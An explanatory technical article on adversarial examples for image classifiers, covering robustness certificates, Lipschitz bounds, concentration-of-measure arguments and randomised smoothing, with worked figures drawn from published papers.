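# Robustness certificates and sensitivity metrics for large models with high-dimensional inputs

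## What do robustness certificates and sensitivity metrics claim?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's output stays the same when its input changes within a stated limit. A sensitivity metric is a score, usually estimated rather than proved, of how strongly the output reacts to small input changes. Researchers developed both for neural networks, the trained mathematical functions behind most current systems that recognise images or generate text. They had found that a network with excellent test results can fail on inputs that a person cannot distinguish from ones it handles correctly. Anyone who wants to use such a network in a car, an aircraft or a hospital needs a figure for how much disturbance it tolerates. Certificates and metrics both provide one, but the two figures mean different things, and either is easy to overinterpret.

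The finding dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched by optimisation for the smallest change that would produce a different label. For every network and every picture they studied, they found one that was hard to see. In their best-known examples, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labels a series of barely altered photographs "ostrich". They used the term "adversarial examples" for inputs altered slightly and deliberately to make the model's output wrong.

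Random noise does far less damage than deliberate changes. In the same work, a classifier was still right about half the time when noise made handwritten digits almost unreadable, while deliberate changes less than a tenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Certificates concern the worst change possible within the limit, whether or not anyone intends it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, keep the word "attack" for convenience but note that nothing in the mathematics requires intent.

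### Balls, radii and guarantees

To prove that small changes do not matter, one first has to fix what "small" means. To a network an input is a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the input dimension, d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so d = 150,528. A perturbation δ is a list of d changes, one for each value, and a norm turns that list into a single size. Two norms dominate the literature:

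- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, however many other values also change.

The perturbation ball of an input is the set of all inputs within distance r of it in the chosen norm. This ball is the usual threat model, which is the stated set of alterations that a robustness claim covers. A rotated photograph typically lies far outside any small ball around the original, so a robustness claim about that ball doesn't cover rotation.

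A certificate at input x and radius r asserts that every x′ in the ball of radius r around x receives the same prediction as x. The certified radius is the largest radius that a given method can certify at x. A method is sound if it never certifies an input whose prediction can change within the ball. When a sound method fails to certify an input, the input may be vulnerable, or the method may be too weak to prove that the prediction is constant within the ball.

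A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. As Brau and colleagues point out, a model that is confidently wrong at x stays confidently wrong throughout the certified ball. A classifier that gives every input the same label would have a certificate everywhere. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at a given radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) tested randomised smoothing on ImageNet photographs. This method certifies the model's majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. At an l2 radius of 0.14, it certified 70.06% of the images, but certified accuracy was 56.08%, so about one image in seven had a certificate for a wrong label.

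Guarantees also differ in whether they hold for each input or only on average. A pointwise guarantee holds for each certified input separately, though with randomised smoothing there is a small, stated chance of sampling error. A marginal guarantee holds on average over future inputs and may fail for particular ones. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a marginal guarantee because the pointwise one takes a lot of computation. Their smoothing baseline runs the model 2,000 times per image, while their substitute needs only one run for the certification step. The resulting guarantee is weaker: on average, the method will approve at most 5% of future inputs despite a perturbation having flipped the prediction. If night-time pictures made up 5% of what a camera sees, this guarantee would allow the method to wrongly approve every one of them.

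### Bounding the distance from both sides

Every input lies at some distance from the nearest input with a different prediction. Practitioners usually can't compute this distance for a large network, so they bound it from above and below.

An attack is an algorithm that searches for an adversarial example. If it finds one at distance 3, the nearest one is at most 3 away, so an attack gives an upper bound, and a better search gives a tighter one. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) compared two attacks on an ImageNet classifier, GoogLeNet, measuring each perturbation's l2 length as a fraction of the image's own. The paper's new attack needed 0.19% on average. The older fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the same amount in the most harmful direction, needed 4.7%. Part of that gap arises because the older method used one step size for all images,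 chosen to fool the network on 90% of them. Still, an evaluator using only the older attack would have estimated the network to be about 25 times as robust.

A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest input that changes the model's prediction. If a sound method certifies a radius of 0.5, no attack, current or future, can change the prediction within that radius. Over a whole test set, certified accuracy is at most the true robust accuracy, which is at most the accuracy under a given attack (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026, *LiST*). When the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is narrow, the two give a close estimate of true robust accuracy. When it is wide, the model may be fragile, the attack weak or the proof loose, and the two figures alone are not enough to tell which.

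### Why margin divided by Lipschitz constant is a certificate

The simplest way to obtain a lower bound is to use the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest number L such that ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 6 points, and this lead, as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant 2. An input change of size 1 can then shrink the lead by at most 2 points, so a change smaller than 6/2 = 3 cannot close it. Dividing the lead over each other class by that lead's Lipschitz constant, and taking the smallest result, gives a distance within which no class can overtake "cat". Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove this for every lp norm, including l2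 and l-infinity, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

Often only a constant L for the whole list of scores is available. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, show that in the l2 norm the certified radius is then

radius = margin / (√2 · L),

where the margin is the lead of the top score over the second. The √2 has a plain origin. A movement of fixed length in the space of scores closes the gap fastest if it splits evenly, lowering the winner and raising the runner-up, and that closes √2 times the length of the movement.

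The formula requires L, which is infeasible to compute exactly for a deep network. Szegedy and colleagues bounded it by multiplying the constants of the separate layers. The product is a valid bound because each layer can stretch a difference by no more than its own constant, but it assumes that every layer stretches the same difference by the maximum. The eight layer bounds they list for AlexNet multiply to about 790,000, excluding its normalisation layers. With a margin of 10 points, the formula would certify an l2 radius of roughly nine millionths, which is sound but too small to be useful. They correctly concluded that large bounds do not show that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds rule them out.

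Tsuzuku and colleagues measured where the slack in the certificate arises. For an ordinarily trained network, their computed bound on L was about 40 times their estimate of the true global constant. Replacing the global constant with one for the neighbourhood of each input would have increased the guaranteed distance by a further factor of only 1.13. The distance found by an attack was 1.82 times the distance calculated from these local constants. In that network at least, most of the looseness came from the bound on L rather than from dividing a margin by a constant.

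### When the constant is only an estimate

Weng and colleagues estimate L from samples to compute a score called CLEVER. They sample many gradients near a given input (the gradient measures how fast the output changes with each input value), use extreme value statistics to estimate the largest gradient, and divide the margin by that estimate. The method runs on large ImageNet classifiers and doesn't require an attack.

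CLEVER's output has the same units as a certified radius but no guarantee. If the samples miss a steep spot, the estimated Lipschitz constant is too low and the radius too large. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He showed that rounding the input to 255 steps before it enters a fragile network makes nearly every gradient that CLEVER can sample zero. The network then gets a high CLEVER score, although it is still fragile.

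Most sensitivity metrics, including CLEVER, do not prove that a model is robust. CLEVER at least estimates a lower bound on the distance to a changed prediction. Average gradient size and the susceptibility ratio, a score from chaos theory for how much a network amplifies an input perturbation, do not estimate a distance at all. The true distance can be larger or smaller than any distance inferred from such a score. These scores may still rank models usefully, but they cannot replace a proof.

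### A linear classifier in both norms

For one kind of model all these figures agree, and it is worth working through. A linear classifier with two classes computes f(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, and predicts by the sign of the result. Its gradient is w everywhere, so there is no steep spot to miss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the exact distance from x to a changed prediction:

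- In the l2 norm it is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the straight-line length of the weight list.
- In the l-infinity norm it is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

The l2 and l-infinity distances to the decision boundary are both a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, and only the constant changes with the norm. Suppose a linear model has two inputs with weights 3 and 4, and its score is 10 above the boundary. The l2 distance is 10/5 = 2, where 5 is the l2 norm of the weights, and lowering the two inputs by 1.2 and 1.6 reaches the boundary. The l-infinity distance is 10/7, or about 1.43, where 7 is the sum of the weights, because lowering both inputs by 1.43 reduces the score by 3 × 1.43 + 4 × 1.43 ≈ 10.

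With two inputs, the l2 and l-infinity distances are similar. They differ far more when the classifier takes the 150,528 values of an image, each between 0 and 1, with every weight equal to plus or minus 0.01 and the score again 10. The l2 distance is then 10/3.88, or about 2.6, and the l-infinity distance is 10/1,505, or about 0.0066. Digital images usually store each value in 256 levels, 1/255 apart, so changing every value by about 1.7 levels can flip the prediction. With four times as many values and the same score and weight size, the l2 distance halves and the l-infinity distance falls to a quarter.

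In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples arise because many tiny input changes, each aligned with its weight, add up to a large change in the score. They tested this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Shifting every pixel value by 0.25 raised the error to 99%.

### What an l2 radius means for an image

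The same arithmetic converts a guarantee from one norm to the other. If each of d values changes by ε, the l2 length of the change is ε√d. The largest l-infinity ball that fits inside an l2 ball of radius r therefore has radius r/√d, since the corners of a larger one would lie outside the l2 ball. For the 224 by 224 colour image, √d is about 388. The table applies that factor to four cases, again with pixel values from 0 to 1.

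| Case | l2 length | Change per value when all values change equally |
|---|---|---|
| Radius in the ImageNet test of Zargarbashi and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.09/255 |
| l2 certificate of radius 1 | 1 | 0.66/255 |
| One brightness level everywhere | 1.52 | 1/255 |
| Eight levels everywhere | 12.2 | 8/255 |

An l2 certificate of radius 1 guarantees robustness to a change of less than one brightness level when every value can change. The l-infinity ball it covers contains no 8-bit image other than the original. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should ignore changes too small for the sensor to record, and a certificate of radius 1 does not quite guarantee this for changes spread over the whole image. Covering a change of 8/255 in every value would require an l2 radius about twelve times as large.

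The l2 certificate of radius 1 does cover a change in a single value from black to full brightness, or shifts of a tenth of the range in a hundred values. Converting an l-infinity certificate to l2 is even more restrictive. An l-infinity certificate of 8/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only 8/255, about 0.03, because an l2 perturbation may be concentrated entirely in one value. A particular model may tolerate larger perturbations than the conversion guarantees, but the certificate alone does not prove it. A radius therefore means very little without its norm, the input dimension and the scale of the values.

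Two questions remain. The first is whether a guarantee about a ball around one input still covers any disturbance that matters in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and whether any method can certify a ball big enough to do so. The second is whether an engineer can use a good figure, proved or estimated, to predict how often the model will fail in use, on inputs that nobody certified and under disturbances that no norm describes.

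## Why can tiny perturbations change predictions when inputs have many dimensions?

A small perturbation can change a classifier's score a lot if it pushes every input value in the harmful direction at once. Random noise pushes some values one way and some the other, so most of its effect cancels. The gap between the two effects grows with the number of input values. This arithmetic doesn't settle whether typical photographs must also lie close to an error. Some theorems imply that they must, but under assumptions that photographs probably don't meet.

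### Random steps and worst-case steps

If a model's score is linear near the input, with gradient g, a step δ changes the score by g·δ. Among all steps of l2 length r, the step along g changes the score most, by r‖g‖. In a random step, only the component along g affects the score. The squared components of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d in a random direction, which gives a component a typical size of 1/√d. A random step of length r therefore changes the score by about r‖g‖/√d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, where d = 150,528, the worst-case step has about 388 times the effect of a random step of the same length.

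For the earlier linear classifier, with 150,528 weights of plus or minus 0.01 and a score of 10, a chosen perturbation with an l2 norm of about 2.6 flips the prediction. If a tester instead adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, to every value, the noise has an l2 norm of about 97. This is about 37 times as large, yet it typically changes the score by only 0.97. Flipping the prediction takes a change of 10, more than ten standard deviations, so the tester would almost certainly never see it happen.

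The same effect appears whenever the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes, is roughly flat near the input. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, consider an input at distance ε from a flat boundary and draw noise uniformly from a ball of radius δ around it. Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

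½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2).

At d = 150,528, this chance is below 10⁻³²⁸ if the noise ball's radius is ten times the size of the smallest successful attack. If the radius is a hundred times that size, the chance is still at most about 1 in 3,700.

Sutton and colleagues also tested trained networks. Their attack succeeded on 94.2% of ImageNet images for ResNet50 and 97.07% for VGG19, two standard image classifiers. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each vulnerable image, up to ten times as long as the smallest attack they found. At least one of the 2,000 changed the prediction for 2.5% of the images with ResNet50 and 1.4% with VGG19. They also trained networks to separate pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs (d = 3,072). Random noise up to twice the attack's length changed the prediction for 0.17% of vulnerable test images, and noise up to ten times its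 length did so for 40.57%.

Noise should be more effective at the lower dimension, since √d is only 55, but a perfectly flat boundary would give at most about 0.02%, far below 40.57%. The flat model therefore correctly predicts the direction of the effect but overstates its size. Either the real boundaries curve towards the images, or the search missed shorter attacks.

Passing a noise test is therefore weak evidence of robustness to chosen perturbations. Noise of length δ reliably finds a flat boundary only if the boundary is closer than roughly δ/√d. Sutton and colleagues show the other side of this with a model in which typical inputs move ever closer to the boundary as d grows. In that model noise keeps finding errors at a steady rate, so a modest margin is what hides the vulnerability from random testing. Adding noise during training did not help much either: on CIFAR-10 it barely reduced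 vulnerability to attack and cost a lot of accuracy. (Randomised smoothing uses noise to certify a majority vote, not to search for errors in the underlying model.)

### Concentration of measure

The arithmetic so far explains why noise misses a nearby boundary, but not why the boundary is near. One proposed explanation is concentration of measure, which means that high-dimensional distributions tend to put nearly all their probability close to any set that is not too small.

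The standard example is the unit sphere in d dimensions, the set of all points at distance 1 from a centre. Any point on it can be chosen as the north pole. The height of a random point above the equator is its component along the direction of the pole, which is typically about 1/√d. At d = 150,528, about 99.7% of the surface lies within 0.008 of the equator, whichever pole is chosen. The surface of an ordinary globe is not concentrated this way. The southern hemisphere and all points within 0.01 of it together cover at least 99.96% of the high-dimensional sphere.

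An isoperimetric inequality extends this from hemispheres to sets of any shape. Among all sets that cover a given share of the sphere, a round cap gains the least area when widened by a fixed distance. So if a classifier's errors cover some share of the sphere, a typical point is at least as close to an error as it would be if the errors formed a single cap.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) turned this into a bound on the average distance to the nearest error in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Suppose errors fill 0.1% of the sphere. A random point's height above the equator follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. A normal variable is more than 3.09 standard deviations above its mean with probability 0.1%, so a cap covering 0.1% of the sphere begins 3.09/√d above the equator. Typical points lie near the equator,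 so their distance to an error is at most about 3.09/√d, or 0.008 at d = 150,528. By comparison, two random points on the same sphere are about 1.41 apart.

Better accuracy increases this distance only slowly. The bound is 4.75/√d, or 0.012, at an error rate of one in a million, and 6.0/√d, or 0.015, at one in a billion. Reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a billion does not quite double the distance.

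### What the impossibility results assume

Gilmer and colleagues tested their bound on artificial data. Each input was a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a small neural network had to identify the sphere. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along the surface of their sphere, so that the true label stayed the same, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere was 1.25 apart. When the researchers repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

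Their theorem applies to any model that makes some errors, but a model could solve this task perfectly by measuring the distance from the centre and comparing it with, say, 1.15. Gilmer and colleagues found that a simpler network, built from squares of its inputs, learned a perfect solution when it had unlimited data. When trained on only a million points, it again passed random testing, but most of the 500 axes of its ellipsoidal boundary were too long or too short. These mistakes in length cancelled out for a typical input, but an attack could target the axes where they did not.

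*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that does better on the same spheres by linking points that are closer together than a threshold. Two random points are almost always about 1.41 apart on the inner sphere and about 1.84 apart on the outer one, so a suitable threshold links only inner points. The paper argues that a classifier built on these links makes almost no errors, with or without an attack, even with a modest amount of data. The vulnerability that Gilmer and colleagues observed therefore came from their models' remaining errors, which were avoidable on this task.

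Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for errors. They consider inputs in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1, and assume that each class spreads its probability widely. Let U be the highest density of a class anywhere in the cube, where U = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. The classifier must also assign that class's label to no more than half of the cube, which is true for all but at most one class. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate the conclusion for the l2 norm. With probability at least

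1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

a random member of the class is either misclassified or within distance ε of a different prediction.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this covers at least 99.3% of the class for any classifier. At d = 150,528, an l2 distance of 1 spread evenly across the values changes each by less than one brightness level, so no classifier could be usefully robust on such data. However, U = 1 means that the images are spread evenly over the cube, and such images look like television static, not natural images.

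The guarantee is also much weaker in the l-infinity norm. For example, a classifier might only check whether a single value is above 0.5. On evenly spread data, an attacker must change that value by 0.25 on average, and changing all the other values by the same amount doesn't help. The average l-infinity distance is then a quarter of the brightness range, however large d is.

The theoretical model of Sutton and colleagues combines high accuracy, resistance to noise and vulnerability to attack. Two classes occupy overlapping balls of radius 1 whose centres are 2ε apart, neither class is too dense anywhere in its ball, and the classifier is the flat boundary halfway between the centres. If each class is evenly spread and ε = 0.05, their theorems give the following bounds at d = 150,528:

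- The classifier mislabels a random input with probability below 10⁻⁸¹.
- All but about one input in 10¹³ can be flipped by a perturbation of length 0.07.
- Noise from a ball of radius 2.5, fifty times ε, flips a random input with probability of at most about 1 in 5 million.

In this model the gradient points at the nearest error, so an attacker can find that error by calculating the gradient once. Sutton and colleagues extend the results to arbitrary data distributions, provided that the boundary is a moderately warped plane. Their theorem covers only classifiers with such boundaries, so it no longer rules out a more robust classifier for the same task.

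### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

The cube theorem depends heavily on U. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, which confines each class to a small part of the cube. Even if this reduced the volume only as much as halving the range of every value would, the class would occupy a fraction 2^(−d) of the cube, and U would be at least 2^d. At d = 150,528, the formula would then give no guarantee until ε reached about 182, which is equivalent to changing every value by nearly half the brightness range.

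Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this exception and suggest thickening a thin set of images by adding a little noise to every value, then applying the theorem to the thickened set. That set has a volume, but with small noise the volume is still exponentially small, so this step recovers little of the guarantee. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues review a result by Pal and colleagues showing that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. This condition is not sufficient, because the classes must also be far enough apart.

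Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of dimension alone by enlarging MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits. They replaced each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the dimension by b² without adding information. Classifiers with ordinary training became much easier to fool on the enlarged images. But the researchers proved that the best achievable robustness does not get worse. The l2 perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of b, which is the same change per pixel.

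One half of the proof uses a classifier that first averages each block back to one pixel, then applies the best classifier for small images. A perturbation of length bε in the large image changes those averages by a length of at most ε, so the combined classifier is at least as robust to perturbations of length bε as the small-image classifier is to perturbations of length ε. When Shafahi and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, the tolerated perturbation did double when the images grew from 28 to 56 pixels a side, and again from 56 to 112. The ordinary networks were fragile on enlarged digits because of how they were trained.

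Shafahi and colleagues also compared two tasks of nearly equal dimension, MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 values and CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute much of the difference to the greater variety of the photographs, which corresponds to a smaller U. This is plausible, but comparing trained networks cannot show whether the data limits robustness or the networks fall short of that limit.

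*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measured the limit more directly. Its method looks for a set of images to represent a classifier's errors. The set must contain a given share of the images and gain as few others as possible when expanded by the allowed perturbation. If photographs were strongly concentrated, every set containing that share would cover most of the data when expanded. For the l-infinity norm, the method draws boxes around dense clusters of images and counts everything outside the boxes as error. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) repeated the search with half-spaces, which lie on one side of a flat boundary. In a check on a normal distribution for which the theoretical answer is 84.13%, the half-space method gave 84.18%.

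The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255 per value, next to an adversarially trained network of 2018.

| Classifier or error set | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| Set found by Mahloujifar and colleagues, similar error | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| Set found by Mahloujifar and colleagues, lower error | 5.94% | 18.13% |
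| Set found by Prescott and colleagues | 5.22% | 6.28% |

With the best set, an attack adds only about one percentage point of error. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of vulnerability on these image sets, and the numbers support that conclusion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, similarly treats the sphere results as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

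However, neither team shows that any training method could learn a classifier that errs only inside the error set. Learning a robust classifier may be hard even where one exists. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites results in which robust training needs far more examples, or far more computation, than ordinary training. Both concentration studies also used small images, with at most 3,072 values each.

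### Directions in which the data do not vary

Gilmer and colleagues had already found a clue to where the errors of real networks lie. On MNIST, they constructed a half-space along the direction in which the digits vary most. It contained 1% of the images, and the average image was 6.59 away from it. An ordinary network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. A second half-space, along a direction in which the digits hardly vary, contained just 0.01% of the images, but the average image was only 0.084 away from it. Errors can therefore be both very rare and very close if they lie in directions in which the data hardly vary.

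The intrinsic dimension of a data set is the number of independent directions in which realistic inputs vary. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates it at roughly 20 for a class of natural images, compared with an input dimension of 150,528. This leaves many directions in which a perturbation can move an image away from realistic inputs. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) argues that adversarial examples arise because training places the decision boundary correctly along the low-dimensional surface that contains the data but leaves it wrong just off that surface.

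Suppose a linear model is trained on data that vary in exactly 20 directions and are zero in all the others. Gradient training only adds multiples of training inputs to the weights, so the weights in the unused directions keep their random starting values. Suppose these values have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the useful part of the weight vector has length 1. With about 150,000 unused directions, the unused part has length 3.88 and the whole vector has length about 4. The unused weights don't affect accuracy, but they reduce the l2 distance to a changed prediction to about a quarter of what it would be if they were zero. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) proves that, in two-layer networks, a larger gap between the input dimension and the intrinsic dimension doesn't change performance on ordinary data but makes a normally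 trained network more vulnerable to perturbations that move inputs off the data surface.

Low intrinsic dimension thus keeps the impossibility theorems from applying, because the data fill almost none of the cube, but it also leaves ordinary training with almost no information about most directions. It can't fully explain the sensitivity to tiny perturbations, since the attack on the concentric spheres found errors without leaving the data surface.

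Salvatore and colleagues also measured the dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. They started from random noise images and adjusted each one until the network reached that confidence. For a standard ResNet-50, the resulting images varied in more than 130,000 of the 150,528 input dimensions. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, they varied in more than 135,000, even when the text was gibberish. A set that extends in nearly all directions comes close to almost every image, which would explain why a short step can reach any class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions had higher accuracy under attack, but even the most robust networks had regions with far more dimensions than the roughly 20 of natural images.

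This evidence is suggestive, but the sampling method weakens it. Random noise images already vary in every dimension. If each one lies close to a confident region for every class, the adjustments are tiny, so the adjusted images keep nearly all of that variation. The high dimension may then partly reflect how close every class is, and a correlation across 18 networks does not show which causes which.

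Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied the effect of resolution by shrinking high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes, which changed the dimension but kept the subject the same. Attacks became easier as resolution rose, both on ordinary networks and on networks built to be robust, even though each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space, which should in principle make robustness easier to achieve. Forcing a particular wrong label took only a little more distortion than causing any error, and the difference shrank as images grew. The researchers leave open whether the cause lies in the data or in the networks.

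As with the enlarged digits, if each small image consists of averages over blocks of a larger one, a classifier can average the blocks and then apply the best low-resolution classifier, with the same accuracy and the same tolerance per value. The best achievable robustness therefore cannot fall as resolution rises. When trained networks do become more fragile at higher resolution, the added fragility comes from their design or training, because a classifier without it exists.

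### Limits on all classifiers and limits of training

The isoperimetric bounds apply to every classifier, but only for the data distributions they assume. For data distributed uniformly on a sphere, any model with a 0.1% error rate has errors within about 3.09/√d of a typical point. No comparable theorem exists for photographs because nobody can write down their distribution. The best measurements on small images suggest that any such limit would allow far more robustness than trained networks achieve.

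The factor of √d does not depend on the data, but it compares two kinds of step and does not measure the distance to the decision boundary. If the score is linear near an input, that distance is the margin divided by ‖g‖, and both depend on training. A network with a large enough margin and a small enough gradient would resist chosen perturbations even at d = 150,528. None of these theorems rules out a certificate of useful size for photographs.

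## How large a guarantee can randomised smoothing give on high-dimensional inputs?

Good implementations of randomised smoothing correctly classify and certify about half of ImageNet's photographs at an l2 radius of 1, and fewer than a third at a radius of 2. The number of times the model has to run and the amount of noise it can tolerate limit these figures. A higher input dimension shrinks the radius that smoothing can certify in the l-infinity norm, but does not by itself shrink the l2 radius, although some papers suggest that it does.

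### From noisy votes to a radius

Later work builds on the procedure that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, introduced. For each input it takes four steps:

1. Make 100 copies of the input, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and run the classifier on each copy. The most common label becomes the candidate.
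2. Run the classifier on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute from this count a lower bound p on the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the candidate label. The bound holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above ½, return the candidate with a certified l2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network labels 99,000 of the 100,000 copies "cat". The lower bound p is then about 0.989, Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. For each input, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large.

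The certificate applies to the majority vote, which Cohen and colleagues call the smoothed classifier, and not to the underlying network's answer on a single clean image. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any architecture and size. But the network has to recognise very noisy images. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224 by 224 colour image has an l2 length of about 194, far more than the certified radius of 1.15. Training only on clean images does not prepare a network for this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same level of noise.

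### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

The formula uses nothing about the network except p, so it must hold for every classifier with that p, including the most fragile one. If an attacker shifts the input by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The region that the classifier labels "cat" contains at least a share p of the original cloud, and the guarantee depends on how small a share of the shifted cloud it can contain.

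That share is smallest when the "cat" region consists of points that are likely under the original cloud and unlikely under the shifted one. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of these two likelihoods depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The most fragile classifier therefore predicts "cat" up to some threshold in that direction and another class beyond it, so its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on the best test for telling two distributions apart.

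The rest is one-dimensional. To contain a share p of the original cloud, the threshold must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) beyond the input. A shift of length r brings the centre of the cloud closer to it, and the share of "cat" votes falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This lower bound stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a shift of length 1 leaves "cat" with at least 61% of the vote. The dimension d does not appear in the bound because the Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, however many there are.

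The result is another case of a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Applying Φ⁻¹ to a label's vote probability p gives a score that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance. The margin is Φ⁻¹(p), since Φ⁻¹(½) = 0, and dividing it by 1/σ gives the certified radius. Multiplying the layer bounds for AlexNet gave a constant too large to be useful, but here the constant depends only on the noise, not on the network.

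Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius follows from p alone, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same p changes its prediction. A particular network may still be much more robust than its certificate. For example, a classifier with a one-dimensional input might output "dog" in an interval centred on the input and "cat" everywhere else. If just under half of the noisy copies fall in the interval, the smoothed classifier predicts "cat". Moving the input in either direction puts fewer copies in the interval, so the smoothed prediction never changes. The certified radius is nevertheless close to zero because p is only just above one half.

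### The limit set by sampling

A finite number of votes limits the size of the certificate, even for a perfect classifier. If all n votes agree, the best lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), because a label with a smaller probability would win all n votes less than 0.1% of the time. The largest certified radius is therefore σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)). The table gives this radius for σ = 0.5.

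| Model runs, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Largest certified l2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 0.9966 | 1.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 2.17 |

These limits apply to any model and any input. Going from 2,000 runs to 100,000 takes 50 times as much computation and increases the largest radius that can be certified by about 40%. Certifying a radius of 3 would take about 7 billion runs. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 runs of ResNet-50. At that speed, 7 billion runs would take about three months per photograph.

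The ceiling is proportional to σ, so adding noise is the easier way to raise it, but more noise also reduces accuracy. The next table gives the certified accuracy, in per cent, that Cohen and colleagues measured on 500 ImageNet photographs.

| l2 radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy without attack) | 67 | 57 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 46 | 38 |
| 1 | 0 | 37 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 29 | 26 |
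| 2 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The zeros come from the sampling limit, which for 100,000 runs is a radius of 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.91 at σ = 0.5. (The paper's summary table pairs the 19% at radius 2 with σ = 0.5, which must be an error because that radius is above the limit.) Certifying a radius of 2 for 19% of the photographs means accepting an accuracy of 44% on undisturbed ones.

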